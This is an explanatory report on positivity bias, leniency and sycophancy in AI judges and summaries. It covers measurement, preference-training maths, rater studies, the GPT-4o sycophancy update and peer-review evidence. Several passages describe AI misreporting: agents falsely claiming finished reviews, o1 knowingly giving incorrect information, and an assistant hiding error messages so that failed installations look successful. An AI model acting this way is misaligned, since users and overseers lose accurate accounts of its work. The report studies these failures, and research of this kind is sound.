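# Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Assessments and Summaries

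## What positivity bias is and how it is measured

Positivity bias in AI-generated assessments is a systematic error in which a language model rates work more highly than a stated standard warrants, or overestimates the chance of a good outcome. People now use language models to summarise reviews, mark essays, referee papers, check code and report on the models' own progress, so this bias can affect many decisions.

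*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A coding agent (a language model that can read files and run commands) had to make a missing identifier appear in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. It wrote one plausible line of code. A second copy of the same model reviewed the patch and estimated an 85% chance that it was correct, noting that the line matched how the program handled similar identifiers. The patch failed because another part of the program dropped the identifier after the new line fetched it and before the results went out. Another copy, told to look for bugs, found this problem and gave the patch a 25% chance of being correct.

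A single 85% estimate that turns out wrong is little evidence of positivity bias, since well-calibrated 85% estimates should fail about 15% of the time. To show bias, the estimates must be too high on average over many cases. In this study, reviewers built on one of the models tested gave patches an average 73% chance of success over 100 tasks, but 35% of the patches worked.

### What the term covers

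Positivity bias is systematic, so a judge that is merely erratic does not have it. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five AI judges with human experts on 302 answers. One judge, Grok 4.3, scored some answers well above the experts and others well below, and the errors nearly cancelled out. It was unreliable but showed little overall leniency. To detect a bias in either direction, evaluators have to average the errors with their plus and minus signs kept.

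Leniency is positivity bias in scores or pass/fail verdicts. In verdicts, it is best measured by the false acceptance rate, the share of bad work that a judge passes. *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study of feedback on school students' faulty code, found that AI judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones, a false acceptance rate above 75%. A model overclaims when it reports work or success that the record of its actions contradicts.

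Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, so it requires a cue from the user about what that is. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes such a cue the first condition for using the term. In the example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user states that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. A model that over-marks an anonymous essay, with no hint of what anyone hopes to hear, shows positivity bias without sycophancy. Sycophancy can also occur without positivity bias, as when a user says a rival's paper is worthless and the model agrees. Excessive praise is near the border between the two. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measure it against what the contribution and the person's expected ability warrant, so "Great work!" suits a five-year-old who has done a simple sum but is too much for an engineer who has done the same.

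Self-preference is rating one's own output, or that of a related model, above equally good work by others. A judge that scores harshly can still show it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and then score and rank all eight answers to each without seeing which model wrote them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. Conversely, a judge that gives every model high scores will appear to prefer its own work if nobody checks how it scores the rest. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) traced an apparent self-preference to two judges with inflated ratings and to real differences in quality.

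General overconfidence is too much certainty in either direction. For example, a model is overconfident and too pessimistic if it gives a start-up a 95% chance of failing when half of such start-ups survive.

Two other usages can cause confusion. Some linguists use "positivity bias" to describe tone. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, applies the term to the finding that machine text sounds more cheerful than human text, though a cheerful sentence may still report a bad result accurately. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, reserve "bias" for shifts in judgment caused by irrelevant features, as when a judge prefers a wrong answer because it sounds excited. If the judge accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it missed the mistake, they call that an error. This report's broader definition includes both, provided the mistakes tend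 to be favourable, because it is disputed whether favourable judgments come from preference or incompetence.

### Four yardsticks

Positivity bias in a summary is measured by comparing the summary with its source text. If nine of twenty customers complain about a battery and the summary reports only that buyers love the screen, the summary is more favourable than its source. This comparison doesn't require testing the product, so it doesn't show whether the customers were right. It does require a rule for what a fair summary should keep, since every summary leaves out most of its source.

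AI-generated reviews and grades can usually be checked only against human scores, which vary between graders. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) found that two human graders of the same exam differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, and that this average ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 depending on the pair of graders. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two people using the same detailed rubric gave the same mark on about 45% of questions. Averaging over many scripts removes much of this noise, but not a bias that the human graders share. In *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (2026), the AI's average mark for programming coursework was 59.95 and the human average was 80.53. The study suggests that human markers tend to give students the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases, but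 it is unclear from the averages alone whether the model was harsh or the teachers were lenient.

The same models can look severe by one measure and lenient by another. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models mark 56 student projects, and all seven gave lower marks than the teaching assistants, by 6 to 48 points on average. Alexander also took a strong AI-written project, to which the same models gave 95% on average, and planted faults in it one at a time. With a wrong headline result, it still got 92%. Only invented data lowered the mark sharply. The small drop for the wrong result is partly due to the rubric, which has 26 items, so a single fault can lower the mark by only a few points. Even so, a reader who relied on the mark would not learn that the main finding was false.

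Forecasts and testable tasks have outcomes to compare a model's judgments against, so generous human ratings don't distort the measurement. The usual measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about four in five of the patches it gives an 80% chance of working will work. Measuring this takes many cases and a reliable test, since a weak set of software tests will pass bad code and make an over-generous reviewer look accurate. Much of what people ask models to judge, such as whether an essay argues well, never has an outcome. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) also point out in *OptimismBench* that the common measures of calibration error ignore its sign, so a model that is off by five points on average could be optimistic, pessimistic or neither.

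Their own benchmark relies on consistency between a model's answers, which needs no outcome. They ask for the probability that something will succeed and, separately, for the probability that it will fail. The two should add up to 100. The excess or shortfall is what they call Skew:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100, with both probabilities in per cent.

A model that answers 70 and 40 has a Skew of +10, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as optimism. When a scenario included the probability, every model repeated it correctly, so an inability to handle percentages does not explain the discrepancy.

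Skew can show that a model treats two versions of one question unequally, but not that the model is too optimistic about the world. A model that gives 90% to success and 10% to failure, for ventures that succeed half the time, is far too optimistic but has a Skew of zero. A model that overestimates whichever outcome the question names gets a positive Skew. GPT-5.4-mini appears to do this, since its average estimates for good and bad outcomes were both above 50. Cho and Koshiyama introduce the problem with a start-up rated 70% likely to succeed and 15% likely to fail, but those ratings have a Skew of −15 and so count as pessimistic.

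### Average level and discrimination

A judge that is too generous on average has a different fault from one that fails to separate good work from bad. Suppose three judges mark four essays that deserve 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10.

| | Deserved | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Essay 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Essay 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Essay 4 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
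| Average | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Average error | | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Best minus worst | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Judge A is consistently lenient, and subtracting two marks from each of its scores makes them all correct. Judge B has no bias on average, but its scores are useless because it gives nearly the same score to work of very different quality. This fault is called score compression, and subtracting a fixed number of marks can't correct it. Because B over-marks the weakest essay by three marks and under-marks the best by three, it would look lenient on a set of mostly weak essays. Judge C is lenient and also compresses its scores.

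Discrimination is how well a judge's scores separate good work from bad, regardless of their average level. Researchers often measure it by correlating the scores with human marks. When work either succeeds or fails, they often use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

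With real judges too, an average close to the human one doesn't guarantee a high correlation with human scores. Among Alexander's seven graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the teaching assistants' average, at 6.3 points below it, but had the lowest correlation with their marks, 0.46. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 41.2 points below the teaching assistants and had the highest correlation, 0.74. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an exam grader built on Claude Code that resembles Judge A. Its marks averaged 0.68 higher than the human grader's and had a correlation of 0.97 with them. The fully AI-written peer reviews in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) are closer to Judge C. They gave higher scores than human reviewers to papers at every level of quality, and their scores barely rose as the papers got better.

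### How a text predictor becomes a judge

Every one of these judges began as a base model, which is trained only to predict text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide, illustrates how a base model continues a request as text instead of following it, so a request to mark an essay may produce a second request and no mark. Developers first train the model on demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses, until it answers requests.

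The next stage, preference training, rewards outputs that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. In the classic version, people rank several responses to the same prompt. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score predicting how much people would like it. The assistant then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation, which needs less computation, skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons. The human ratings may also come from earlier work. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used an existing reward model and collected no new human ratings. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a software test, developers can reward correctness directly.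 *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, recommends this partly because learned judges "can be flattered, padded, and fooled".

An AI judge is a language model that scores work, compares it with other work, or marks it pass or fail. It receives the work, usually with a rubric, and writes a verdict. A reward model does a similar job but returns only a number. AI judges can also fill that role, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used their scores as the reward for training other models. A judge's bias can therefore be passed on to the models trained on its scores.

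### Three accounts of the pattern

There are three possible explanations for why the OpenLibrary reviewer gave 85%. They can all be true at once, in proportions that vary by task, but they lead to different predictions.

One explanation for positivity bias is preference training. People prefer encouraging answers, so the reward model learns to score encouragement highly, and the assistant learns to be encouraging even when it assesses work. If this is right, base models should show little of the bias, and strong work should have its scores raised about as much as weak work until it reaches the top of the scale. Rewording the prompt should change the scores but not make a lenient model harsh.

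Another explanation is that the model lacks skill. A model that cannot find the flaws in weak work has no reason to give it a low mark, so it gives nearly everything the mark that passable work gets. If so, base models should do no better, and strong work should be marked about right or even a little low. A sterner prompt should lower all marks without widening the gap between good and bad work. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports the expected pattern, with large inflation for papers that human reviewers rated poorly and smaller inflation for those they rated highly. Any scale with a maximum mark would produce some of that difference, though, because highly rated papers have less room to be inflated.

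On the last account, models have no general tilt, and the direction of an assessment depends on the task and its wording. A request to confirm that a patch works invites approval, while a request for bugs invites objections. If this is right, base models should lean either way depending on the question, and preference training should not add a constant shift. A harsh prompt should lower the marks of strong work, just as a kind one raises the marks of weak work, and rewording a prompt should be able to reverse the direction of the bias. Cho and Koshiyama saw a reversal in a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios. Skew was positive for all seven models when they rated the importance of opportunities and risks, but negative for six of them when they recommended for or against acting.

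## The view that preference training teaches models to judge favourably

According to the preference-training account, AI models judge leniently because raters prefer encouraging answers. There is good evidence that raters do prefer such answers and that training can amplify this preference. It is much less clear that an assistant trained this way also becomes lenient when judging other people's work.

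### How training enlarges a small preference

Reward models typically use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for choices between two options. Each answer has a reward, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a reward 0.2 higher raises a response's chance to 55%. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. If raters choose the more favourable of two otherwise equal assessments 55% of the time, a well-fitted reward model will therefore score the more favourable one about 0.2 higher.

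Developers then train the assistant to earn high rewards, but with a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the assistant could end up repeating whatever odd phrasing happened to score highest. The training tries to maximise

average reward − penalty strength × drift

where drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the classic form of preference training.) Each output's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward / penalty strength), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling cancels out when two outputs are compared, which leaves

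odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward bonus / penalty strength)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to word an assessment favourably or unfavourably, the bonus for favourable wording is 0.2 and the penalty strength is 0.1. The multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4, so the odds of favourable wording rise from even to 7.4 to 1. The assistant then words 88% of its assessments favourably, although the raters preferred favourable wording by only 55 to 45. The table shows the same calculation for other values, also starting from even odds.

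| Raters who prefer favourable wording | Reward bonus | Favourable share, penalty strength 1 | Penalty strength 0.5 | Penalty strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |

At a penalty strength of 1 the assistant simply matches the raters, and any weaker penalty exaggerates their preference.

Training makes little difference if the starting model almost never produces the behaviour. The same multiplier of 7.4 raises a rate of 0.1% only to about 0.7%. A majority preference among raters also doesn't guarantee a positive bonus, because the bonus depends on the average log-odds, which lopsided defeats pull down sharply. Suppose a reply that agrees with the user gets 60% of the votes in nine match-ups and 1% in a tenth. It gets 54% of the votes overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, so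 light training would make agreement rarer.

These results assume unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, so the 88% shows how much effect training can have and doesn't predict how a real assistant would behave. To see whether real reward models contain such a bonus, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from increasingly large batches made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. The reward therefore favoured correction on most questions, but in their tests a model trained against a reward model was still more sycophantic overall than the version it started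 from.

### What raters reward

The best-known evidence on human raters comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human preferences that Anthropic gathered to train its assistants. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but in the Bradley-Terry model a shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a bonus of 0.24, slightly more than in the worked example.

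A second experiment used prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared replies that endorsed the misconception with replies that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored the endorsement above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. The endorsement usually lost to corrections that also explained the mistake, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. This was a severe test, since each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Crowd-workers, who couldn't look anything up, also tended to choose the explained corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs, so some of their errors probably came from being unable to tell which reply was right.

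Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined hh-rlhf along with two other collections and found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreeable replies. The other collections were Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two chatbots, and Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. An AI judge graded how far each reply went along with the user. In hh-rlhf, the chosen reply was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

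Much of that agreement was deserved. When the user made a correct factual claim, raters in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by more than 14 points, as expected if they value accuracy. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and hh-rlhf raters by 3.4, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. A developer's choice of raters and instructions may therefore determine whether the reward model learns to reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a dataset full of correct user claims could teach a model that agreement is rewarded whether or not the user is right.

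Raters also seem to like a cheerful tone. In April 2025, LMArena (now Arena), the company behind Chatbot Arena, published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an analysis of votes by the tone of the answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Length and formatting explain part of this, since the coefficient for a very positive tone fell from 0.042 to 0.029 when the regression included them. Cheerful answers may also be better answers, as the analysis acknowledges. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which LMArena suggests reflects users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. But LMArena instructed the classifier that labelled tone to ignore how positive the content was and look only at style. A cheerful reply that a proof is wrong would have counted as positive, so these votes don't show that people prefer favourable verdicts.

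### What reward models reward

Evidence on stated confidence bears more directly on judging. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a standard test set for reward models and added a confidence rating on a scale from 0 to 10. They compared two copies of each answer that differed only in this rating, which was between 7 and 10 in one copy and between 0 and 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the answer was one that raters had rejected. A model trained by direct preference optimisation showed the same pattern. The confidence rating is in effect a verdict on the answer, so training a model on the reward models' scores would reward it for rating its own work highly.

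*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suggests that the cause may be a dislike of doubt more than a preference for certainty. Plain statements received an average reward of 4.03. Adding a phrase that stressed certainty lowered the average to 0.82, and adding a hedge lowered it to −1.86. Human raters similarly had no preference for emphatic answers but were biased against hedged ones. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to leave out its doubts, including doubts in a code review that might have warned the reader of a problem.

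Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested how ten public reward models score one-word answers. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process, and each vocabulary held between about 128,000 and 256,000.) Positive words scored higher than negative ones, as expected. One model gave top scores to "love" and "wonder", while another put "freedom" first. When the researchers asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher. This counts against the idea that reward models simply favour positive language, since the same models favoured whatever suited the question.

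The study did find that, for the positive question, eight of the ten models separated good words from very good ones more sharply than bad words from very bad ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because developers usually ask raters which reply is better and seldom which is worse. If so, a reward model may be poor at judging how bad a bad answer is, even if it is not lenient on average.

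When AI judges replace human raters, their rubrics can introduce a preference for agreement that no person expressed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They had another model write a rubric for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 37.9% with a neutral judge and 36.9% after training on rubrics for the opposite values. With 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions. The mechanism is real, but even rubrics for values selected to encourage sycophancy raised the rate by only about two percentage points over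 the neutral judge.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The company wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

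A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, each with its own weight, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

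Under the formula, a modest change in weights could have a large effect. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the old reward took 0.1 off flattering replies and the new signal added 0.2, for a net bonus of 0.1. With even starting odds and a penalty strength of 0.1, the share of flattering replies would rise from 27% to 73%.

OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. They relied partly on user approval, which had helped to cause the problem and so was unlikely to reveal it. Automated tests looked good, and users in a trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the favourable results.

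The episode supports the claim that rewarding approval can change a model's behaviour within a single update. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It is also a better example of sycophancy than of positivity, because OpenAI said the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions.

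### Rewarding the appearance of success

Preference training could produce favourable reports even if raters wanted only good work, provided they cannot see all of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that installs graphics software by typing commands. The rater sees only a log of the session, and the assistant can redirect error messages so that they don't appear in it. The rater therefore has to guess whether a log without errors means that nothing went wrong.

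Suppose, for illustration, that a working installation is worth +1 and a failed one −1, and that a rater who sees a clean log thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. The rater then values a clean log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Hiding the error in a failed installation therefore raises its rating from −1 to 0.6, so training makes hiding errors more common, though the rater never wanted that and may be unaware of it.

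Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, which is 1.6 for the hidden failure. If training increases this error, they call it deceptive inflation. The rater also undervalues a successful installation by 0.4, so the assistant can gain by filling the log with proof of its success, even if it does the task somewhat worse as a result. They call this overjustification. They prove that when events fully determine what the rater sees, the behaviour that training favours will show at least one of these two faults unless it also has the highest true value.

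The argument depends on raters failing to allow for the assistant's habits. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaved would discount clean logs by the right amount, which would close the gap. Real raters can't do this, especially with a new model whose habits nobody has studied.

Finished models show some signs of the predicted behaviour. In a safety report cited by Lang and colleagues, OpenAI wrote that o1, its 2024 reasoning model, sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out important information. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files. When agents missed at least one file, they still explicitly claimed that the review was complete 53% of the time. The prompts expressed no opinion for the agents to echo, so sycophancy in the usual sense doesn't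 explain these claims. Training that rewards apparent success would explain them, as Greenblatt (2026) also proposes in an essay, but testing finished models can't show which stage of training caused the behaviour.

This mechanism has a clear advantage over the first because it doesn't require raters to like flattery. It applies most directly to models that report on their own work, and its prediction is less clear for models that judge someone else's. A rater who can't check a code review may reward one that confidently approves the patch, but may also reward a long list of faults, some of them invented, because it looks thorough. When raters can only partly check a model's judgements, training can reward the model for looking competent, and in some settings harsh criticism looks more competent than praise.

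### Judging a stranger's work

A model that marks an anonymous essay has no user to please, so evidence of sycophancy doesn't by itself explain leniency there. According to the formula, training multiplies the odds of whatever feature earns the bonus, and that feature could be agreement with the user or favourable judgment in general. Shapira and colleagues have agreement in mind. In their account, raters lean towards whichever stance the user takes, and can do so for users on opposite sides of the same question. If the reward model has learned only this preference, a response to a prompt without a stance earns no bonus, and training should not change assessments of anonymous work.

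Sharma's team tested feedback directly, but their design leaves open whether preference training teaches models to judge favourably. They asked five assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, first without stating any preference. The comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Because the comments without a stated preference served as the baseline, the experiment can't show whether they were already too kind. The team also found that the difference between comments on liked and disliked texts grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but this can happen without comments becoming more positive on average.

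Two further results suggest that sycophancy depends heavily on who is asking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models prompts written to invite undeserved agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The rate was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. If sycophancy depends this much on the user, it should weaken when no user is present.

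Learning to flatter users could still plausibly make a model lenient in general. People who ask for comments on a piece of work have often written it themselves and usually hope to hear that it is good. In such conversations, agreeing with the user means judging the work favourably, and a reward model trained on them may not learn to distinguish the two. Raters do reward approval of users' own efforts. Where the user's claim about their own actions or work was valid, the chosen reply was more agreeable by 15.1 points in hh-rlhf, 11.5 in Chatbot Arena and 3.1 in Community Alignment. An assistant could learn from this to praise any work submitted for feedback, even an anonymous essay.

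The confidence experiment by Leng and colleagues is the best evidence for this view, because the reward models favoured high confidence ratings even though no user had expressed a view. But those ratings were of the model's own answers. A direct test would give raters and reward models two equally well-written assessments of a stranger's work, one favourable and one unfavourable, with an independent check of which is right. None of the studies above ran such a test, so the claim that preference training makes models lenient towards strangers is still extrapolated from how models treat users and their own answers.

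### Positivity in human writing

The bias may also begin before preference training. Dodds and colleagues reported in 2015 that human writing is positive on average, and base models learn to predict human writing. A model trained on far more praise than criticism could produce favourable assessments because they are the more likely text, even if no rater had rewarded them.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) offers some evidence of a positive tilt before preference training. Models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose small sums, on a scale from −50 to +50. People rate gains and losses about equally in this task, but eight of nine trained assistants rated gains more intensely than equal losses. The one base model tested, Llama 3.1 405B, did the same, with average ratings of about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. Marks and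 Vollberg call the base-model result preliminary. Rating imagined feelings about money is also quite different from marking an essay, and the asymmetry mostly disappeared when the models chose between gambles instead of rating outcomes one by one. Even so, the base-model result counts against attributing the tilt entirely to preference training.

A positive bias in human writing could also enter through the reward model, since developers usually build reward models from language models already trained on ordinary text. Christian and colleagues found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten reward models when the question asked for the best thing ever, and in seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, so favouring common words partly means favouring positive ones. After the researchers allowed for how positive each word was, frequency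 had an effect in only two models for the "best" question but in eight for the "worst". Frequency therefore seems to matter separately from positivity, at least for negative questions. The researchers suspect that the preference for common words comes from the base model. If so, some of what looks like human raters' preference comes from the text used to train that model.

The two causes can work together, because the formula multiplies the odds that a model starts with. Suppose human writing has taught a base model to favour good verdicts by 3 to 1, so that 75% of its assessments are favourable before preference training. Training with the multiplier of 7.4 would raise that to 96%. Someone who tested only the finished assistant could easily attribute the whole bias to raters. Sharma's team found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, after pretraining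 and training on demonstrations. They concluded that these earlier stages had probably contributed, but that a reward model strongly opposed to sycophancy should have trained it away.

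## The view that models cannot tell weak work from strong: evidence from peer review

According to the lack-of-skill account, models inflate scores because they miss faults, not because they are biased toward praise. Peer review is a good test of this account because some large conferences publish their human reviewers' scores.

### How missed faults raise the pass rate

Suppose a judge passes good work with probability q1 and rejects bad work with probability q0, so that its false acceptance rate is 1 − q0. If the true share of good work is θ, the judge will on average report a pass rate of

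θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

The work a judge passes includes both good work and bad work it fails to catch. If 35% of the work is good, and the judge passes 90% of the good work but catches only half of the bad, it passes 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.64, or 64% of the batch. The share of good work then appears nearly twice as large as it is.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this bias changes direction when the true pass rate reaches (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1). Below that point the judge reports too many passes, and above it too few. For the judge in the example the turning point is about 83%, so it would overstate the pass rate of all but the strongest batches. A judge that makes mistakes equally often on good and bad work has its turning point at 50%. The table compares the two judges.

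| True share of good work | Reported share, even-handed judge (q1 = q0 = 0.75) | Reported share, lopsided judge (q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 58% |
| 35% | 43% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 65% | 82% |
| 90% | 70% | 86% |

The even-handed judge rates weak batches of papers too high and strong ones too low. Leading conferences reject most submissions, so even this judge would accept too many.

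Scores behave similarly. A reviewer who can't tell papers apart but wants to be as accurate as possible should give every paper the average score, as Judge B did with the four essays in the earlier example. This compression of scores toward the average explains why weak papers gain more than strong ones. It doesn't explain why the average would be too high, just as the formula doesn't explain why a judge's errors would be lopsided.

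### Human reviewers who use AI

ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML are leading machine-learning conferences. Three or four reviewers usually score each paper, and an area chair then reads their reviews and writes a metareview that recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so most of the evidence comes from there. In 2024 and 2025 its reviewers chose between scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and a score of 6 or more meant the reviewer leaned towards acceptance.

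*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* analyzes more than 125,000 paper-review pairs. It counts a text as AI-assisted if a detector based on word frequencies estimates that a model wrote more than 15% of it. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews gave human-written papers scores about 0.25 points higher than other reviews did when the researchers adjusted for subject area. The difference was 0.24 points when they compared only reviews of the same paper.

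Nearly all of this leniency went to weak papers. The researchers set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality and compared the rest. When the set-aside review gave a score of 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on average than human ones. For medium and good papers, the gap was close to zero.

Setting a review aside is important because human scores are noisy. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, estimate that real differences between papers account for only about a third of the variation in single reviewers' scores at ICLR 2025. Some papers received low scores by chance, and almost any second reviewer would have scored them higher. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* sorted papers by the same human scores that it compared with the model's, so chance probably accounts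 for some of the large inflation it found for low-rated papers.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* found no significant favouritism towards AI-assisted papers within groups of similar quality, though each group held at most 173 AI-assisted papers, so it could have missed a modest amount. Here too, the overall scores had at first seemed to show favouritism. AI-assisted reviews gave AI-assisted papers 0.63 points more than other reviews did, compared with 0.25 for human-written papers. Among reviews of the same paper, however, the gap between those two figures shrank from 0.38 points to about 0.10, which could be chance. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more from AI-assisted reviews' general leniency towards weak work.

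*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation, provides contrary evidence. In it, the model DeepSeek-R1 reviewed 100 human-written ICLR papers and AI-written papers on the same topics. The AI-written paper scored higher in 66% of pairings and the human-written one in 26%, but human judges didn't share the preference. To save time, the system that wrote the AI papers had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. The high scores may reflect a preference for machine prose, which is the study's main explanation, but they also went to papers with invented findings.

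The effect of AI assistance on real decisions is small but may matter for borderline papers. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) looked at pairs of ICLR 2024 reviews that gave the same paper different scores. The AI-assisted review gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairs. Near the acceptance threshold, papers with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one.

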